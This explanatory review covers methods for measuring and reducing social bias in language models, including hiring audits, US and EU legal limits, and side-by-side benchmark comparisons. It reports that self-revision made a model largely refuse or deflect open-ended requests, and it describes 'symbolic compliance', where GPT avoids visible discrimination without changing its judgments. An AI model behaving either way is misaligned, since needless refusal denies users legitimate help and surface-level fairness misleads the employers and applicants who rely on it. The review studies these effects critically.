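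On ambiguous BBQ questions, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 54.5% to 74.5%, but accuracy on clear questions fell only from 91.2% to 89.0%. The most effective prompting method reached 87.7% on ambiguous questions, but its accuracy fell to 73.0% on clear ones. In a version of WinoBias where the model fills in a pronoun, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices shrank from 25.3 points to 1.0.

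None of these tests involved hiring. The method looks for neurons that link groups with stereotyped words, whereas a screener only has to output "yes" or "no". An applicant's name may already have influenced the model's assessment of the CV before the last layer, so changing neurons there might be too late. Karvonen and Marks edit every layer, which should prevent more of this influence but is also more likely to disturb unrelated abilities. Comparing the two methods on the same CVs would show which effect matters more.

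### Higher scores without more winners

Audits often compare average scores, but many employers interview only the top few candidates. Tristan Botelho and Qingyang Wang of the Yale School of Management examined this difference in *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, using startup pitches instead of CVs. They had OpenAI's GPT make 26,000 evaluations of identical pitches under different founders' names.

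According to the Taiwanese news report *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見* (何, 2026), GPT gave slightly higher scores to pitches with the names of white women, Black men and Black women. It ranked these founders last less often, but they were no more likely to win.

A founder's average rank can improve while their chance of winning stays the same. Suppose GPT ranks five pitches, and a founder has a 20% chance of each place. If the chance of coming last falls to 10% and the chance of coming fourth rises to 30%, the average rank improves from 3.0 to 2.9, but the chance of winning is still 20%.

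Botelho and Wang call this "symbolic compliance", meaning that the model avoids obvious discrimination without changing how it evaluates people. That seems too harsh a reading of this experiment alone, because the pitches were identical and a fair judge should give them an equal chance of winning. The finding is more useful as a warning to auditors, because average scores suggested an advantage that did not affect who won.

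Their second experiment is better evidence for their view. They gave GPT a pitch together with a simulated human judge's biased opinion. GPT raised the score more readily when the judge openly relied on a stereotype than when the judge presented the bias as a neutral business criticism. But GPT could not easily have detected that a particular business criticism was biased, and some such criticisms are correct. To find this kind of bias, an employer would have to compare a human judge's opinions across many applicants.

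### What name swaps miss

The wording of a CV can also reveal gender, and applicants increasingly use language models to write theirs. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment, published in November in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time.

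When models screened these CVs, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. An audit that reported only the average would have missed both differences. Karvonen and Marks had found a preference for women in IT, a male-dominated field, so their result may not apply to other jobs or to model-written CVs.

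The format of the decision also matters. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, notes that an earlier study found models preferred female names when they compared two CVs, but came closer to parity when they rated each CV separately. An employer should therefore audit the format it uses. Systems that score recorded interviews need a different test, because changing the name on a CV cannot show whether a system marks down an accent.

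### What US law allows

Suppose an audit finds that a screener accepts 40% of men and 30% of women. The easiest correction is to lower the cut-off for women, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids this. Employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whichever group would benefit. The ban would probably also cover a rule that changes finished decisions until each group has a set share, as the 2017 correction for image labels does.

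Earlier interventions carry less legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for discrimination, but said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before giving it. Rebalancing the training data or retraining a model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than changing its results.

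Karvonen and Marks's edit is harder to classify. It works at the output stage, but unlike a separate cut-off for each group, it applies the same formula to every CV and doesn't need to know the applicant's race. But lawmakers wrote the 1991 rule with conventional tests in mind, and it is uncertain how the rule applies to changes inside a language model.

### What EU law allows

EU law restricts the personal data that developers can use to correct bias. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to some kinds of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to sex or age. A developer can therefore study a gender gap under the ordinary data rules, but needs a specific legal basis to use data on applicants' race.

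The EU AI Act provides one, which lawmakers widened in 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, says that they adopted the amendments on 8 July and that these took effect on 27 July. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment software, use such data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists some of the conditions:

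- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits any reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias.

Providers must meet all of the safeguards, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The article also extends the permission beyond providers of high-risk systems to companies that build or use other AI systems and models. When the European Commission proposed this extension, EU data protection authorities supported the aim but warned against weakening people's rights over their data, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

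Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk uses such as recruitment now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A supplier of recruitment software is already allowed to use racial data to correct bias, but the Act's high-risk rules do not require it to look for bias until that date.

Name-swap audits use invented applicants, and Karvonen and Marks found their race direction with artificial questions, so neither method needs real people's racial data, and a developer would struggle to argue that such data is strictly necessary for them. A developer could more easily argue that it is necessary for measuring the true-positive-rate gap among real applicants, or for training a model to hide race in real CVs. The deletion rule suits methods that use racial data once, during development, whereas a separate cut-off for each group would need every new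 applicant's race for as long as the system ran.

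## Experiments that compare the methods side by side

Most researchers test a new debiasing method against an unmodified model and a few competing methods, on tests they choose themselves. A developer choosing between methods needs to know how they perform on the same model and tests, and whether a better score means fairer results in use. A handful of studies have looked at this directly.

### Five methods on the models of 2018 and 2019

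Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, ran the first large comparison. They applied five methods to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2, all released in 2018 or 2019:

- **Counterfactual data augmentation:** extra training on Wikipedia text with the group words swapped. For religion, "church" might become "mosque".
- **Dropout:** extra training that randomly switches off more of the model's internal connections than usual, to disrupt unwanted associations between words.
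- **Iterative nullspace projection:** removing the directions that let a linear classifier detect the attribute.
- **SentenceDebias:** subtracting a bias direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for words, from the representations of whole sentences.
- **Self-debiasing:** suppressing words that become likelier when a prompt invites the model to discriminate.

One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "our housekeeper is ..." with three possible endings, one stereotyped ("Mexican"), one anti-stereotyped ("American") and one unrelated ("computer"). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped ending than to the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal score is 50. The table shows results for GPT-2, with perplexity measured after debiasing for gender.

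| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 30.2 |
| Augmentation | 64.0 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 37.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 60.2 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| Self-debiasing | 60.8 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 31.9 |

SentenceDebias had the best stereotype scores but more than doubled the perplexity. A model that chose endings at random would score a perfect 50, so a method can improve the stereotype score just by making the model worse at language.

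Meade and colleagues judged self-debiasing the strongest method. It improved the StereoSet score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and attribute and did little damage to GPT-2's language ability. However, they could not run it on their third test, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), because SEAT examines a model's representations, which self-debiasing leaves unchanged. Their judgment is therefore based on two tests of word probabilities, which self-debiasing adjusts directly.

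Several methods worked less well on biases other than gender. For BERT, four of the five methods lowered the StereoSet score for gender, but only two lowered it for race. On CrowS-Pairs, the set of sentence pairs that Schick and colleagues also used, nullspace projection lowered BERT's gender score from 57.3 to 51.2 but raised its race score from 62.3 to 68.0. One likely reason is that these methods start from word lists, and race has no word pairs as clear-cut as "he" and "she".

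The tests also gave conflicting results. After augmentation for religion, GPT-2 looked slightly worse on StereoSet but nearly ideal on CrowS-Pairs, where its score fell from 62.9 to 51.4 (50 is ideal). CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so that improvement amounts to 12 pairs. SentenceDebias lowered the same score from 62.9 to 35.2, which is further below 50 than the original score was above it.

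### Faulty test items

In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and co-authors examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. They found that it was often unclear what the benchmarks measured. The title refers to a StereoSet item in which "Norwegian" describes a fish, so a model's choice of continuation is not evidence of how it treats Norwegians. Other items change more than the group being mentioned, so a model's preference may have nothing to do with the group.

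Even an item that looks sound can give a misleading result. "American" is a much more common word than "Mexican", so a model may assign a higher probability to "our housekeeper is American" than to "our housekeeper is Mexican" without having learned any association between housekeepers and nationality.

Faulty items make small gains hard to interpret. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items are faulty. A method that flips the model's preference on 50 of those lowers a score of 60 to 55 without changing any answers on the valid items. Most of the improvements in the table above are smaller than that. Meade and colleagues warn that these tests can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased.

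### Bias inside a model and bias in its use

Intrinsic measures assess a model's internal representations, while extrinsic measures assess how the model performs a task. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, illustrate the difference with a program that filters CVs. Qualified women lose interviews if the program has a true-positive-rate gap in favour of men, but the consequences are unclear if its representations place men's names nearer to "career" and women's nearer to "family". About a third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures.

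The most widely used intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which SEAT extends to sentences. For each word w, it calculates

s(w) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The bias is then

d = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / standard deviation of s

If career words average 0.10, family words average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d = 1.6, a strong association between men and careers. A d of 0 means no association.

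Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether changing the WEAT score of word embeddings changes how systems that use them behave. They made embeddings more or less biased by altering the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then trained systems on each version for coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish, and compared the WEAT scores with the systems' performance gaps between groups. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable link between the two.

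In coreference resolution, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gap when the system used word2vec embeddings, but no correlation when it used fastText. In English hate speech detection, one measure of the gap rose with WEAT when the researchers had changed the vectors, but fell as WEAT rose when they had changed the text. A developer who relied on WEAT could therefore have made the detector treat women and men less equally while believing it treated them more equally.

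Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the task itself. The correlation with bias became moderate to high on WinoBias, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), the field increasingly treats bias as a set of measurements, each tied to its context.

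Extrinsic measures can also depend on the gender balance of the test data. Orgad and Belinkov trained one job classifier on Bias in Bios and tested it on the original test data and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in each job, one made by removing biographies and the other by repeating them. They measured the gender gap in precision, which is the share of people labelled with a job who hold it, and correlated that gap with women's share of the job. The correlation was 0.71 on the original data, −0.89 with biographies removed and −0.80 with biographies repeated. The same correlation for the true-positive-rate gap barely changed, from 0.78 on the original data to 0.75 on both balanced versions. Precision depends on how many women and men in the test data hold each job, whereas the true-positive rate is calculated only from people who hold it.

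### Does debiasing survive fine-tuning?

Many developers download a model and fine-tune it for their own task. If the original model's bias carries over, the model's maker could fix the problem once for everyone. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this idea on RoBERTa with two tasks, predicting jobs from biographies and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they applied SentenceDebias at various strengths, added random noise to the model's word embeddings or replaced the pre-trained parameters with random ones.

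These changes had little effect on the finished classifiers. SentenceDebias weakened the link between pronouns and jobs inside the model as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even at 50 times the normal debiasing strength, the gender gaps across jobs followed almost the same pattern as without debiasing (a correlation of 0.96).

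The fine-tuning data predicted the gaps much better than the original model's bias did. When women's share of a job's biographies was 10% higher, the ratio of women's true-positive rate to men's was 6.5% higher. Reducing the original model's bias by about as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Balancing the fine-tuning data also failed. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each job had equal numbers of "he" and "she", but the gaps across jobs hardly changed. Equal counts do not change how the texts describe women and men. In the toxicity task, the fine-tuned model classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Deleting every comment that contained such words helped only when the model had no pre-training, probably because a pre-trained model had already learned from the web that people use "gay" as an insult.

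This helps explain why Meade and colleagues' debiased models did about as well as the originals on standard language tasks after fine-tuning. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what debiasing removed. The model could relearn a stereotype in the same way.

Steed and colleagues tested only two classification tasks and one modest-sized model, and they cite a 2021 study by Xisen Jin and others in which an extra round of fine-tuning against bias did reduce bias in later tasks. Many businesses now use a chatbot exactly as its maker supplies it, so no later training can undo the maker's debiasing. For them, the larger risk is that a test of the model's associations does not predict its decisions.

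### Prompts, training and self-revision in 2026

The broadest recent comparison dates from September 2026. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. One is individuation, which means attending to the person instead of the group. Another is to imagine someone who contradicts the stereotype. Each technique became a three-step procedure, which they gave to a model in three ways:

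- **Prompting:** the procedure goes into the prompt, with or without a worked example.
- **Training:** the model is fine-tuned on 500 biased statements with corrected responses, plus 100 general examples.
- **Self-revision:** the model answers first, then applies the procedure to its own answer.

They compared their methods with eleven earlier ones on two Llama models and a Qwen model, using CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, BBQ, WinoBias and WinoGender (a coreference test like WinoBias). For each test they ranked every method by its distance from the ideal score, then averaged the ranks. Self-revision alone and training combined with self-revision took the top two places on all three models. The combination came first on the smallest model, and self-revision alone came first on the other two.

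Because ranks don't show how large the differences are, the table gives each method's average distance from the ideal over the five tests, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. The last row is a competing method from 2025, also called Self-Debias, which prompts the model to reduce its own stereotyping.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion | Llama, 70 billion |
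|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Prompting, procedure only | 9.8 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Prompting, with an example | 19.0 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Training | 14.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Self-revision | 7.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Training and self-revision | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Self-Debias (2025) | 10.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

Training alone barely reduced bias. Adding a worked example to the prompt made the models overcorrect, which left them more biased on average than with no intervention. With the example, the small Llama preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of CrowS-Pairs items. All three models also scored exactly 0, the ideal score, on both parts of BBQ when given the example, but a model that answers "unknown" to every question gets the same score.

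The psychological techniques may matter less than having the model revise its answer in a second pass. All five techniques gave similar results, and the 2025 prompt achieved 60% to 70% of the improvement from self-revision. Raj and colleagues did not test a second pass without any technique, a comparison that would show how much the techniques add. Self-revision also doubles the time per answer.

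Scores on reasoning tests mostly stayed level or rose. The best result combined an average bias of about 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning questions. Two other methods, DebiasLLMs and BiasEdit, reached similarly low bias but had much lower reasoning accuracy. Training a model on gender alone reduced bias on other attributes by up to 14.8 percentage points (the paper's abstract says 14.8%).

The results for the competing methods deserve some caution, because Raj and colleagues reimplemented all of them. Bi-directional bias attribution, the method that edits single neurons, nearly closed the WinoBias gap in its own paper, but in this comparison it left all three models slightly more biased on average than no intervention. It may depend on careful settings, or its original results may not carry over to other versions of the tests. Another competing method comes from a paper on "source bias",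 the tendency of search systems to favour text written by AI, so its poor results on social stereotypes are not surprising.

Training with self-revision led the benchmarks but did not clearly improve open-ended writing, the kind of text that users read. In one test, GPT-5.5 rated 50 continuations per method. Self-revision cut the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but the model mostly stopped answering, and its score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. In a separate test of how the small Llama portrays groups, self-revision produced no detectable fall in negative descriptions (10.3%, against 10.7% without it).

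### Combining methods from different stages

Since each method misses something, combining them might work better. In 2018 Ji Ho Park and colleagues tried debiased embeddings, gender-swapped data and extra training on a larger dataset to reduce gender bias in abusive language detectors. Combining methods made the detectors fairer than any single method did, but using all three also reduced accuracy on the original data the most.

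Feldman and Peake (2021) built a "fusion model" that used one debiasing method at each stage of the pipeline, and it generally outperformed models that used a single method. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, 2025) discusses their study in a review of 83 publications and observes that most researchers still treat debiasing as a single step.

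Lu and colleagues' coreference results give a rough idea of how debiasing methods combine. If gender swapping and debiased embeddings had worked independently, together they would have left 0.34 × 0.68 = 23% of the bias. They left 17%, so neither method made the other less effective.

Combining methods does not always reduce bias more than using one alone. In Raj and colleagues' study, adding training to self-revision helped the smallest model but left the two larger ones slightly more biased than self-revision alone did. Combinations can also make it hard to tell which part reduces bias. A developer should test each part separately and drop any that doesn't improve the result.

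### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Nearly all of these tests give a model a better score for treating groups alike. In 2025 Angelina Wang and her colleagues argued in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this is sometimes a mistake. The US military draft, for example, applies to men but not to women, so a chatbot that says otherwise is wrong. Calling Muslims terrorists is also more harmful than calling girls terrorists, because it draws on an existing stereotype.

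Their benchmark has 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as the draft law. Others are normative and depend on values, such as how harmful a remark is. Some questions call for a distinction between groups, and others call for equal treatment. The benchmark has two scores:

Difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

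Contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where none was called for)

A good model needs high scores on both measures. Suppose a test has ten questions of each kind. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness, although it would get a perfect result on a name-swap audit. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right group whenever a distinction is called for, scores 100% on difference awareness but 10/(10 + 10) = 50% on the second measure.

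Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups when a question calls for it, was separate from what existing fairness tests measure. Common debiasing methods could reduce this ability. Prompts that told a model to avoid bias tended to push it towards treating groups alike even when the question called for a distinction. The same instruction could help an employer screening CVs but mislead someone who asks a chatbot whether the military draft applies to them.
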